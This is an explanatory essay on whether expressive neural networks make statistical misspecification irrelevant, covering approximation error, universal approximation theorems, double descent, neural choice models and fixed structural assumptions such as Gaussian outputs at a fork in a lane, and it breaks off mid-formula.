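# Whether highly expressive neural networks make misspecification irrelevant

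## What misspecification is and how prediction error divides up

A statistical model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Statisticians have always used simplified models, and they have a well-developed theory of what happens when a model is wrong. One view holds that this theory matters less for neural networks, because a large network can approximate almost any curve and misspecification is therefore a minor problem. The opposing view is that a network is only one part of a model. Somebody still has to decide before training how a score turns into a choice, or which measurements to treat as independent of one another, and a bigger network will not correct a wrong decision.

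### A straight line through a curve

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions $p_\theta$, one for each value of the parameters $\theta$. The set of all these distributions is the hypothesis class, which Kato, Tax and Loog (2022), in *A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification*, write as $H = \{p_\theta : \theta \in \Theta\}$. For a model that outputs plain predictions, the hypothesis class is a set of functions instead, such as every function that a particular network architecture can compute, which is the example in *KKL Observer Synthesis for Nonlinear Systems via Physics-Informed Learning* (2025), a paper on control theory. The model is misspecified when the true distribution $p^*$ lies outside $H$.

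Misspecification is therefore a property of the model class, not of any one fitted model. A network whose training stopped too early may predict very badly even if its class is correctly specified.

Suppose that $y$ equals $x^2$ plus random noise, that $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and that the model is a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error is flat, at a height of 1/3. Someone who read its slope literally would conclude that $x$ has nothing to do with $y$, although $x$ determines $y$ completely apart from the noise. If $x$ runs from 0 to 1 instead, the best line for the same curve is $-1/6 + x$, with a slope of one. A correctly specified line would have the same slope in both ranges. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) show in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that whenever the true relation is nonlinear, the slopes of the best linear fit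 depend on where the inputs fall.

The error from using the wrong model also depends on the range of inputs. Between −1 and 1, the best line has a mean squared error of 4/45, or about 0.089, relative to the curve. Between 0 and 1, the error is 1/180, or about 0.006, which is small enough to ignore for many purposes.

Buja and colleagues split each response into pieces that make this precise. Writing $\mu(x)$ for the true average of $y$ at a given $x$,

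$$y = (\text{best line}) + (\mu(x) - \text{best line}) + (y - \mu(x)).$$

They call the middle piece the nonlinearity and the last the noise. The two are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. *Linear Model and Extensions* (Ding, 2024) includes this result as an exercise. If the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the best line between −1 and 1 has an expected squared error of $4/45 + \sigma^2$, and no amount of data can bring a straight line's expected error below that.

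### The best-fitting wrong model

Squared distance works for lines. To say how far apart two whole distributions are, statisticians mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published it in 1951. Take data from the true distribution $g$, and for each observation compare the probability (or density) that $g$ gives it with the one that the model $f$ gives it. The divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio:

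$$D(g\,\|\,f) = \int g(x)\,\log\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx.$$

The divergence $D(g\|f)$ is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. $D(g\|f)$ and $D(f\|g)$ generally differ, so it isn't a distance in the everyday sense. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the divergence is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ (Stanford lecture notes, *MLE under model misspecification*, 2016), which equals one half when the means are one standard deviation apart.

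The divergence matters here because of its link to maximum likelihood, the standard method of fitting a model, which picks the parameters that make the observed data most probable. In practice this means maximizing the average of $\log f_\theta(x)$ over the sample. As the sample grows, that average settles down to its expected value under the truth, and the expected value splits in two:

$$E_g[\log f_\theta(x)] = E_g[\log g(x)] - D(g\,\|\,f_\theta).$$

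Only the divergence involves θ, so maximizing the likelihood on unlimited data minimizes the divergence from the truth, whether or not the class contains the truth. When it does, the smallest divergence is zero and the method finds the truth. Otherwise, the method converges to the member of the class closest to the truth. Statisticians often call this member the pseudo-true model, meaning the best-fitting wrong model.

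Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) put this result into a unified framework and added tests for detecting misspecification. White credited Berk and Huber with the earlier work on convergence. The result needs some regularity conditions, including that a single member of the model family is closest to the true distribution. In practice, more data moves the estimate toward the best-fitting wrong model but cannot improve it beyond that.

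Whether that model is useful depends on what one wants from it. White noted that the limit may or may not be correct for the particular parameters of interest. Breheny (2025), in *Likelihood with an incorrect model*, gives a mild case in which the data follow a gamma distribution, which is lopsided and never negative, but the analyst fits a normal distribution. With enough data, the fitted normal has the right mean and variance, so someone who only wants the mean loses little. But it has the wrong skewness, and for Breheny's numbers (mean 4, variance 4) it places about 2% of its probability below zero, where no observation can fall.

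Kato and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a car reaches a fork in the lane and the sensible outputs are left and right. A model that assumes a single normal distribution over outputs predicts the average of the two, so the car drives between the lanes. The mean is as correct here as in the gamma example, but nobody should act on it.

Misspecification also affects error bars. White showed that the standard tests are invalid under misspecification and offered more general ones that remain valid, but this only partly solves the problem. Breheny reports that the statistician David Freedman asked in 2006 what use an accurate variance is when the estimator estimates the wrong quantity. Breheny thinks both sides have a strong case, but concludes that fixing the model is better than adjusting the standard errors.

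### Four sources of error

Machine learning usually asks a narrower question than "is this the true distribution?" It asks how large the loss will be on new data, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is. Write $R(f)$ for the expected loss of a predictor $f$ on fresh data. Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four predictors:

- $f^*$, the best possible predictor of any kind, with no restriction to a class;
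- $f_F$, the best predictor in the chosen class $F$;
- $f_n$, the member of $F$ with the lowest loss on the $n$ training examples;
- $\tilde f_n$, the predictor that the training algorithm actually returns, which may fall short of $f_n$.

Adding and subtracting the losses of these predictors gives

$$R(\tilde f_n) = R(f^*) + [R(f_F) - R(f^*)] + [R(f_n) - R(f_F)] + [R(\tilde f_n) - R(f_n)].$$

The term $R(f^*)$ is the irreducible noise, also known as the Bayes risk. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error, the estimation error and the optimization error. Bottou and Bousquet average over possible training sets and omit the noise, since they study only the excess above it. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) includes the noise, but its decomposition ends at $f_n$ and so has no optimization term. It also calls the estimation error the generalization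 error.

| Part of the error | More data | More parameters | Better training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible noise | no change | no change | no change |
| Approximation error | no change | falls | no change |
| Estimation error | falls | rises, in the classical account | no change |
| Optimization error | no fixed direction | no fixed direction | falls |

Misspecification produces approximation error, which depends only on the model class and the true distribution, so sample size does not affect it. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened (the usual loss for language models and classifiers), the approximation error exactly equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the best-fitting model in the misspecified class. This follows from the same identity that explains White's result.

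The entry for more parameters assumes the bigger class contains the smaller one. This holds when someone widens a network, because setting the extra weights to zero recovers the narrower one. The assumption can fail when someone swaps one kind of model for another, and Kato and colleagues point out that such a change can move the class further from the truth.

Estimation error comes from learning from a finite sample. In a simple case that Bottou and Bousquet treat, a class with $d$ parameters trained on $n$ examples has an estimation error of at most a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$. Quadrupling the data halves this bound, and quadrupling the parameters doubles it, which is why the classical advice is to keep models small. Modern networks often have more parameters than training examples, and bounds that count parameters can then become too loose to be informative. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*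 (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews a newer line of work that limits the size of the weights instead of their number. The resulting bounds can remain meaningful however wide the network is, so it is no longer safe to assume that more parameters mean more estimation error.

Optimization error is the hardest of the four to handle for networks, because training them is a non-convex problem and an algorithm can settle on a fit that isn't the best one. Extra width sometimes helps here too. Jiao and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about the starting weights and the data, this error shrinks geometrically during the training of a sufficiently wide network. Driving the error to zero isn't always worthwhile, though. Bottou and Bousquet show that when computing time is the bottleneck, rough optimization over more examples can work better than careful optimization over fewer.

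Terminology varies between papers, which can confuse readers. For instance, Bottou and Bousquet use "estimation error" for what Kato and colleagues call "approximation error", and Kato and colleagues list misspecification separately.

### What misspecification is not

Noise, overfitting and misspecification all raise the error on new data, and from a single test score nobody can tell them apart.

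If we remove the noise from the parabola, so that $y$ is exactly $x^2$, the best line still has a mean squared error of 4/45, averaged evenly over inputs from −1 to 1. The estimated slope also varies from one random sample to the next, because each sample contains different points on the curve. Buja and colleagues show that a nonlinear relation and randomly drawn inputs are enough to produce this variation without noise. Conversely, a model of a fair coin whose one unknown parameter is the probability of heads contains the true distribution, but it can't predict the next toss with better than 50% accuracy.

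Overfitting means fitting accidents of the training sample that do not recur in new data. Freedman's 1983 simulation shows how strong the effect can be. The version that Ding reproduces has 100 observations and a linear model with 50 coefficients, made up of an intercept and the slopes of 49 variables unrelated to the outcome. The regression still appears to explain about half of the variance, because the expected share is $(50-1)/(100-1)$. The model is correctly specified, since the truth, with every slope at zero, is in the class. The spurious fit is therefore entirely estimation error, and more data reduces it. With 10,000 observations and the same 50 coefficients, the expected share falls to about 0.5%.

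The line fitted to the parabola fails in the opposite way. It has two parameters and hardly overfits, but its error is still 4/45 plus the noise with 10,000 observations.

### Well specified and realizable

A class is well specified for a prediction task when it contains the best possible predictor, and the problem is realizable when some member of the class achieves zero loss. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025), a set of lecture notes, points out that being well specified does not imply being realizable. For the noisy parabola, the class of all quadratic functions is well specified because it contains the best predictor, $x^2$, but that predictor still has a loss of $\sigma^2$, so the problem is realizable only if there is no noise. A loss that stays above zero is therefore not, by itself, evidence of misspecification.

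Zero training loss is only weak evidence that a model class is well specified. Bottou and Bousquet call that situation "realizable", and in their setting it improves the bound on estimation error from roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ to roughly $d/n$. But an overparameterized model, meaning one with more parameters than it needs to fit the training data exactly, can reach zero training loss on noisy labels that no predictor could get right on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem with a stricter definition, which requires that the label be an exact function of the input and that the class contain that function. Zhao treats this as a clean starting point for mathematics, not a literal claim about real data, and says the more common case in deep learning is a misspecified class with some members close enough to the target to be useful.

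A class of functions can have zero approximation error without containing the best predictor. Sutherland considers labels that jump from 0 to 1 as $x$ passes zero. No continuous function makes that jump, but a continuous ramp can bring the error as close to the minimum as desired if it is steep enough. The class of continuous functions therefore has zero approximation error, even though no member attains the minimum. For prediction, this is as good as containing the truth, and a growing network could meet this standard.

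A model class that contains every function trivially has zero approximation error, but Sutherland notes that the mathematics of learning then breaks down at the most basic steps. Continuous functions are a more modest target, and neural networks seem able to reach it because of universal approximation, the property that large enough networks come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded region. The remaining question is whether making the class very large does drive the approximation error to zero, including when the network is only one component of the model and the other components stay fixed.

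## The case that expressive networks remove misspecification

The straight line fits the parabola badly because its class contains no curves. People who think misspecification hardly matters any more argue that neural networks solve this problem because they can approximate every curve. For discrete data such as text, networks can also represent practically any probability distribution. Proponents can also point out that very large networks often generalize well, despite classical statistical advice against using such large models, and that AI systems that learn their own structure have repeatedly beaten systems that rely on human expertise. There is good evidence for all these claims, but the exact results are narrower than the claims as usually stated.

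### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer takes an input $x$, a list of $d$ numbers, and computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x+b_j).$$

Each of the $m$ hidden units forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant $b_j$ (the bias) and applies a fixed curve $\sigma$, the activation function. Training adjusts the weights and biases but not $\sigma$.

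Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, assumed that $\sigma$ is continuous and sigmoidal, meaning that it tends to 1 for large positive inputs and to 0 for large negative ones. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some finite network $G$ of this form satisfies $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, proved the same for any closed and bounded region, and allowed $\sigma$ to have jumps as long as it never decreases. They also proved that these networks can approximate discontinuous targets as closely as desired, except on a set of inputs with very small probability.

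A few years later, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) showed in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that, among locally bounded and piecewise continuous activation functions, the theorem holds if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. The theorem therefore covers the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,t)$, which is now very common and isn't sigmoidal because it grows without limit. Polynomials fail because a sum of polynomials of degree $k$ is a polynomial of degree at most $k$. With $\sigma(t)=t$, for example, the network is just a straight line, however many units it has.

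The theorem is easy to prove in one dimension, and Sutherland gives a proof that uses a staircase function. Take a function $g$ on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds $M$, and let each hidden unit jump from 0 to 1 at a point set by its bias. The unit's output weight sets the height of the step. If the steps are $\varepsilon/M$ apart and each step's height equals the change in $g$ since the previous step, the staircase stays within $\varepsilon$ of $g$. The slope of $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ is at most 2, so 200 units are enough to keep the error below 0.01 everywhere.

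For smooth activation functions there is a neater argument, which Li and Kutyniok, in *Expressivity of deep neural networks*, present in modern form. Subtract two units whose weights differ by a tiny amount $h$, and divide by $h$:

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x+b)-\sigma(wx+b)}{h}\;\longrightarrow\; x\,\sigma'(wx+b)\quad\text{as } h\to 0.$$

Setting $w=0$ leaves $x\,\sigma'(b)$, a multiple of $x$. Taking higher derivatives with respect to $w$ gives multiples of $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on, and because $\sigma$ is not a polynomial, each multiple is nonzero for some $b$. A network can therefore approximate any polynomial, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The proof extends this to several inputs by using sums of functions that each vary in only one direction, which can approximate any continuous function of those inputs.

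Hornik, Stinchcombe and White concluded that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a relation between input and target that isn't deterministic. They did not include a wrong functional form among the possible causes. Seven years earlier, Halbert White had worked out what maximum likelihood does when the model is wrong.

The theorem gives no guarantee outside the bounded region, and it doesn't show that training will find the right weights. Cybenko placed no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights, and Hornik and colleagues left to later work the question of how many units a given accuracy requires. A finite network will usually remain slightly misspecified, as the 200-step staircase is. Universality also isn't special to networks. Sutherland remarks that decision trees can approximate anything too, although this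 gets little attention.

### How large the network has to be

With more inputs, the steps of the staircase become boxes. Ten slices per input make ten boxes with one input but $10^{10}$ with ten. Sutherland points out that arbitrary continuous functions require this exponential growth, so it isn't a weakness of the construction. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality.

Smoother functions are easier to approximate. If $f$ has $d$ inputs and $r$ bounded derivatives, Li and Kutyniok show that a deep ReLU network needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/r}$ units for an error of $\varepsilon$, apart from a logarithmic factor. They also show that this is close to the best possible for methods whose weights vary continuously with the target function. But with two derivatives and 100 inputs, halving the error takes $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as many units.

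Data requirements follow a similar pattern. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that the best squared error any method can guarantee for such functions, given $n$ noisy examples, falls in proportion to $n^{-2r/(2r+d)}$. For $r=2$ and $d=100$ the exponent is $-4/104$, so halving the error takes $2^{26}$, or about 67 million, times as much data. Better training cannot improve on this rate unless the target function is easier than the worst function in the class.

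Andrew Barron found a large class of easier functions. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, measures how much a function oscillates by breaking it into waves and adding up their frequencies, each weighted by the size of its wave:

$$C_f=\int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

If $C_f$ is finite, some network with $m$ hidden units has a mean squared error of at most $(2\rho C_f)^2/m$ on a ball of radius $\rho$. Doubling the number of hidden units halves this bound, whatever the number of inputs.

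In the proof, Barron writes the function as an average over infinitely many possible units, then draws $m$ of them at random from the right distribution. The squared error falls as $1/m$, just as the squared error of an opinion poll falls as one over the number of people polled, regardless of the size of the country. This rate depends on choosing the units to suit the function. Barron proved that sums of $m$ terms fixed in advance, such as a standard set of polynomials or waves, cannot guarantee a squared error that falls faster than $m^{-2/d}$ over the same class. For these methods, halving the squared error in 100 dimensions again takes $2^{50}$ times as many terms.

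*Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* adds the cost of learning from $n$ examples. Up to constants, the total error is at most

$$\frac{C_f^2}{m}+\frac{md}{n}\log n.$$

More units reduce the approximation error on the left and increase the estimation error on the right. With the best choice of $m$, the total is proportional to $C_f\sqrt{(d/n)\log n}$, so halving the error takes a little over four times as much data, instead of 67 million times as much.

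This is a strong reply to the pessimistic rates, but the constant $C_f$ can itself grow with the dimension $d$. Barron notes that it is often exponentially large in $d$, although he also gives many examples in which it grows only like $d$ or $\sqrt d$. $C_f$ is finite if all the target's derivatives up to an order just above $1+d/2$ are square-integrable, which for 100 inputs means derivatives up to order 52. With that much smoothness, Stone's formula gives a rate of about $n^{-0.51}$, nearly the same as Barron's. The two results aren't equivalent, because $C_f$ is also finite for some less smooth functions, but much of the improvement comes from assuming a better-behaved target. Barron also knew of no algorithm that provably finds a good network in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

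A second reply is that real data occupy only part of the input space. Li and Kutyniok give the example of a 100-by-100-pixel colour image, which has 30,000 input numbers. Most settings of those numbers look like static, and photographs may lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions. If so, the rates depend mainly on the dimension of the surface. If it has five dimensions and the function has two derivatives, Stone's exponent becomes $-4/9$, and halving the error takes less than five times the data.

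Some ways around the curse of dimensionality work less well. Li and Kutyniok also discuss Korobov functions, a class with bounded mixed derivatives, for which the number of units grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/2}|\ln\varepsilon|^{3(d-1)/2+1}$. This rate still depends on the dimension $d$ through the exponent of the logarithm. In 100 dimensions, at an error of 0.01, the expression is about $10^{100}$, roughly the same as the ordinary rate for two derivatives. The advantage appears only at far higher accuracy.

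Depth also helps. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs about 350 units to approximate $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ to within one part in a million. Li and Kutyniok describe a deep network that repeatedly folds the interval in half. Each extra stage adds a few units and cuts the error bound by a factor of four, so ten stages are enough. More generally, Sutherland cites the result that if a computer can calculate a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in time $T$, a network of size proportional to $T^2$ can calculate it too. Functions that require exponentially large networks therefore can't be computed quickly by an ordinary program either. If the process that generates the data is an efficient computation, approximation error need not be the main obstacle, though finding the right weights may be.

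### Any distribution over a finite set of outcomes

So far the target has been a function, but misspecification concerns whole distributions. When there are finitely many possible outcomes, a network can deal with this almost completely. Davis and Motamed (2022), in *Approximation Power of Deep Neural Networks*, describe classification as finding a network whose outputs approximate the probability of every class given the input. The usual last step is the softmax, which turns scores $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities:

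$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The softmax can produce any set of positive probabilities, because setting $z_k=\log p_k$ returns exactly $p_k$. It can't produce a probability of exactly zero, but a very negative score gets close. The softmax therefore puts practically no restriction on the distribution, as long as the scores can be any functions of the input.

At the fork in the lane, a model with a single normal distribution steers the car between the two lanes. A model with a softmax over 100 intervals of steering angle can instead put half its probability on the left and half on the right. The remaining error comes from the width of the intervals and shrinks as they get narrower.

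For text, the chain rule of probability extends the argument from one outcome to a whole sequence:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The chain rule of probability holds for every distribution over sequences. For example, the probability of "the cat sat" is the probability of "the", times the probability of "cat" after "the", times the probability of "sat" after "the cat". An autoregressive language model uses this factorization, predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from everything before it. It needs no grammar and, unlike models that generate several tokens in parallel, no assumption that words are independent. Trained with the usual logarithmic loss, it would approach the true distribution of the text, given unlimited data, perfect optimization and a large enough network.

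This is probably the best single argument for the view that misspecification has become a minor problem, though it has some small gaps. If a model has a fixed-length context window, its predictions cannot depend on anything before the window. The last layer also usually computes token scores as weighted sums of $h$ internal numbers, where $h$ is much smaller than the vocabulary size. The log-probabilities for every context are then weighted sums of the same $h+1$ patterns, which excludes some distributions. Both restrictions weaken as models grow, so on balance they support the optimistic view.

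The number of possible contexts is a bigger difficulty. Hornik and colleagues proved that a network with $n$ hidden units can reproduce any function exactly at $n$ chosen points. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a limited window allow only finitely many contexts, so some network can produce the correct scores for all of them. But there are already about $6\times10^{18}$ contexts of four tokens, so a guarantee that requires one unit per context is useless in practice. Any network small enough to build has to treat many contexts alike, and whether it groups them well depends on regularities in language that the theorem doesn't cover.

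Matching the training data perfectly would not help either. Most long passages occur only once in a corpus, so the training sample contains one continuation for each. A model that reproduced the sample exactly would give that continuation a probability of one and every alternative a probability of zero. Its loss would be infinite if the same passage appeared in new text followed by a different word, so the network has to give some probability to continuations that are missing from the sample.

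### More parameters than data

Large networks trained until they fit their data almost perfectly often do well on new data, although classical statistics predicts that a network flexible enough to fit everything will do badly between the training points. The theorem about $n$ points gives a reason for that concern, because it holds for random labels as well as meaningful ones. Yet in some settings, adding parameters beyond the number needed to fit the training data improves performance on new data further. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. As the model grows, its error on new data first falls, then rises to a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the training data exactly, and then falls again.

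Belkin, Daniel Hsu and Ji Xu analysed a case simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of 100 independent, normally distributed inputs plus noise. All the inputs matter equally, together they contribute a variance of 1, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. An analyst has 40 examples and fits a linear regression to $p$ of the inputs. Up to $p=40$ this is ordinary least squares. Beyond that, many sets of weights fit the data perfectly, and the analyst picks the one with the smallest sum of squares. For $p\ge 42$ the expected squared error on new data is

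$$\frac{p}{100}\left(1-\frac{40}{p}\right)+\left(1-\frac{p}{100}+0.04\right)\left(1+\frac{40}{p-41}\right).$$

The first term is the part of the signal that 40 examples can't determine. The second comes from the noise and the omitted inputs, which act as additional noise. For $p\le 38$ the first term is zero and the last bracket becomes $1+p/(39-p)$.

| Inputs used | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
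| 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 25.7 |
| 60 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.67 |

The regression with all 100 inputs has more than twice as many parameters as examples and fits the noise perfectly, yet it predicts best. (Because the inputs matter equally, the error curve lacks the first of the two falls in double descent.) Up to $p=99$ the model leaves out at least one relevant input, and at $p=100$ it contains the true function. In this case, making the model bigger removes the omission and also reduces the total error.

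However, an error of 0.67 is still far above the noise level of 0.04. Overparameterization made the large class usable, but 40 examples are too few to find the right member, even though the class is correctly specified. With 200 examples and the same 100 inputs, the expected error would be about 0.08.

The formula also helps explain benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. With $p$ well above 40, fitting the noise in the outcomes adds only $0.04\times 40/(p-41)$ to the error, because the noise is spread thinly over many weights. Adding irrelevant inputs until there are 4,000 would cut this added error to about 0.0004, but the analyst would lose 99% of the signal, because the method spreads the signal thinly too. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out in 2020 when linear regression avoids this loss. Roughly, the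 signal has to lie in a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot, while a very large number of weak directions absorb the noise. Benign overfitting is therefore possible only for some data, and an analyst cannot tell from a perfect training fit whether their data is of that kind.

### A network that learns a utility function

Research on travel choices puts several of these claims to the test at once. Economists often assume that people choose between two options according to the difference in utility, a number for how much someone values an option. In the binary logit model, the probability of choosing the first option is

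$$s(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-V(x)}},$$

where $V(x)$ is the utility difference and $x$ contains facts such as price, travel time and income. The traditional model makes $V$ a weighted sum of the inputs, plus any squares or logarithms that the researcher thinks of adding. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Networks for Choice Analysis*, replaced the weighted sum with a network of five layers of 100 ReLU units and kept the logistic curve at the end.

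They simulated choices with 20 or 50 input variables and between 100 and a million observations. Since they knew the true choice probabilities, they could measure how far each estimate was from them and how often it predicted the wrong choice.

In one simulation, the true utility included the square of every input. A plain linear logit can't fit a curve that rises and then falls, because its probability can only move in one direction as an input increases. With about 1,000 observations, it had already reached the best fit possible for a linear logit, which was still wrong, and a thousand times more data did not improve it. The neural network was not given the squared terms, but its estimates approached the true probabilities at around 100,000 to a million observations. It also outperformed the logit on much smaller samples.

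When the true utility was linear, the logit did only slightly better than the network. The network had about 2,000 times as many parameters, and a traditional measure of its complexity was roughly three million, more than the number of observations in the largest sample. Even so, its estimation error fell almost as fast as the logit's, and both errors were close to the minimum at around 10,000 observations. Wang and colleagues also derived a bound based on the size of the weights, which was much tighter than one based on the number of parameters but still loose compared with the simulations.

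The comparison somewhat favors the network, because the logit had no squared terms. A researcher who guessed the right form could have added them and would probably have needed far fewer observations than the network. A network spares researchers from guessing the form of the utility function, but it needs more data than a correctly specified logit.

A third simulation hid 5 of 20 relevant variables, or 20 of 50. The network still did better than the logit, but its error no longer approached the minimum, and Wang and colleagues warn that universal approximation applies only to the information a model receives. They count the remaining gap as approximation error. A bigger network would not close this gap, because no function of the visible variables could remove it. That makes it irreducible noise for someone who only wants to predict choices from those variables, but a serious omission for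 someone who wants to know the full utility function.

The results on real choices look like a mixture of the simulations. Wang and colleagues used a US survey of about 780,000 trips to predict how people travelled and why. The logit was more accurate with around 1,000 observations, but the network was more accurate with over 10,000. The logit stopped improving at about 1,000, while the network was still improving at 500,000. The network's estimated probability of driving rose with distance but levelled off, while the logit's rose in nearly a straight line. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the survey supports the claim about prediction better than the claim about recovering utility.

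All the simulated people chose according to the logistic curve built into both models, so the experiments tested whether a network can learn $V$ when the rest of the model is right. If people had followed a different curve, the network could still have matched their choice probabilities with two options and no restriction on $V$, because every probability between 0 and 1 corresponds to some value of $V(x)$. But the $V$ it learned would not have been the true utility difference.

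### The bitter lesson

The final argument is historical. *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton, argues that general methods that use growing computing power have eventually beaten methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. Sutton's examples include chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997 while many researchers were still trying to encode human understanding of the game, and Go, where search combined with learning from self-play had similar success about 20 years later. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods and later deep networks replaced hand-designed rules and features. Sutton argues that building in knowledge helped at first in each field but later held back progress.

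If this pattern holds generally, the best response to a doubtful assumption is to remove it and let the network learn that part of the model from more data. The travel survey fits the pattern on a small scale, since the traditional specification did better than the network with 1,000 observations and worse with 10,000.

Successful networks have still kept some built-in structure. A convolutional network, long the standard for images, applies the same small set of weights at every position, on the assumption that a pattern useful in one corner is also useful in another. In a small example from Li and Kutyniok, this reduces the number of free weights from 30 to two. They also show that with enough layers such networks can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, so having fewer weights need not make them less expressive. Transformers, which large language models use, make weaker assumptions.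 Their attention layers compute from the data which positions to combine, and can imitate convolution when that is useful. The trend has been toward weaker assumptions, but even these make some functions much easier to learn than others.

Sutton's examples are also all problems where researchers could check the result directly, which limits how far his lesson applies. The rules of chess determine who won, and a transcript shows whether a speech recognizer identified the right words. Researchers could therefore replace every hand-built part between the input and the result. Nobody can check an estimated utility directly, because a survey records which trip someone took, not how much they valued it.

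## The case that fixed assumptions survive any network

In the travel-choice simulations, the network could learn any utility function, but the logistic curve that turned utilities into choices was fixed. Most models that contain a network have a fixed part like this, and critics of the optimistic view point out that universal approximation does not apply to it.

### A network inside a fixed structure

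The whole model has the form $S(f)$, where $f$ is the network and $S$ is everything else. In the binary logit model, $f$ gives the utility difference and $S$ applies the logistic curve to it. In a regression trained on squared error, $f$ gives the average outcome and $S$ places a normal distribution with a constant spread around it.

Let $F_m$ be the functions that a network of size $m$ can compute, $L(S(f))$ the expected loss on new data, and $L^*$ the lowest loss that any model could achieve. The approximation error then splits in two:

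$$\inf_{f\in F_m}L(S(f))-L^*=\underbrace{\Big[\inf_{f\in F_m}L(S(f))-\inf_{\text{all }f}L(S(f))\Big]}_{\text{functional approximation error}}+\underbrace{\Big[\inf_{\text{all }f}L(S(f))-L^*\Big]}_{\text{structural gap}}$$

The term in both brackets is the loss when the best function of any kind replaces the network. As the network grows, the functional approximation error goes to zero, provided that small changes in $f$ make only small changes in the loss. The structural gap does not depend on $m$. For example, if a model's last step is to exponentiate the network's output, the model can produce only positive numbers, so it will never predict that a company loses money, however large the network is.

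This much is nearly a tautology, and an optimist can accept it. The disagreement is about how large the gap is in practice and whether anyone would notice it.

Vowels (2020), in *Misspecification and Unreliable Interpretations in Psychology and Social Science*, makes a similar distinction. Functional misspecification means using an equation too simple for the relationship it describes, and flexible learning methods can help with it. Structural misspecification, in Vowels's narrower sense, means wrong assumptions about which variables cause which. Vowels warns that repeating a study or enlarging its sample fixes neither problem and may only strengthen confidence in a wrong conclusion.

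For one type of model, researchers have measured both parts of the split. A variational autoencoder explains each data point $x$ by hidden variables $z$. Its encoder network reads $x$ and outputs a distribution $q(z|x)$, which should match what the rest of the model implies about $z$, written $p(z|x)$. But $q$ has to come from a fixed family, often the normal distributions. If $q^*$ is the member of that family closest to $p$ for a given $x$, then, as *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) sets out,

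$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{D(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{D(q\,\|\,p)-D(q^*\,\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

The approximation gap comes from the fixed family, and the amortization gap comes from the encoder. In the experiments of *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018), each accounted for nearly half of the total gap on images of handwritten digits, but the amortization gap was much larger on colour photographs. A larger encoder reduced the total gap, mainly by shrinking the amortization gap.

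### The Gaussian assumption at a fork

Suppose that drivers at a fork in the lane steer to −1 or +1 with equal chance, with a normal spread of 0.1 around each value. A network trained on squared error learns the average, 0.

Squared error amounts to assuming a normal (Gaussian) distribution with a constant spread. Letting the network choose the spread as well does not rescue the prediction. The best normal distribution still has a mean of 0, with a variance of $1+0.01=1.01$. Its divergence from the truth is

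$$\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\cdot 1.01)-\left[\ln 2+\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\cdot 0.01)\right]=\tfrac12\ln 101-\ln 2\approx 1.61\text{ nats},$$

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. The first term is the model's average loss, and the bracket is the entropy of the true distribution, which is the lowest loss possible. A gap of 1.61 nats means that the model typically gives the drivers' actual choices about a fifth of the probability density that it should. About half of the model's probability lies between −0.7 and 0.7, where almost nobody steers. More careful drivers would make matters worse, since each halving of their spread adds about 0.69 nats.

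A normalizing flow removes this gap. The model draws a number $z$ from a standard normal distribution and passes it through an increasing function $g_x$, whose shape the network sets for each input $x$. The density of an outcome $y$ is then

$$\log p(y|x)=\log\varphi\big(g_x^{-1}(y)\big)+\log\left|\frac{d}{dy}\,g_x^{-1}(y)\right|,$$

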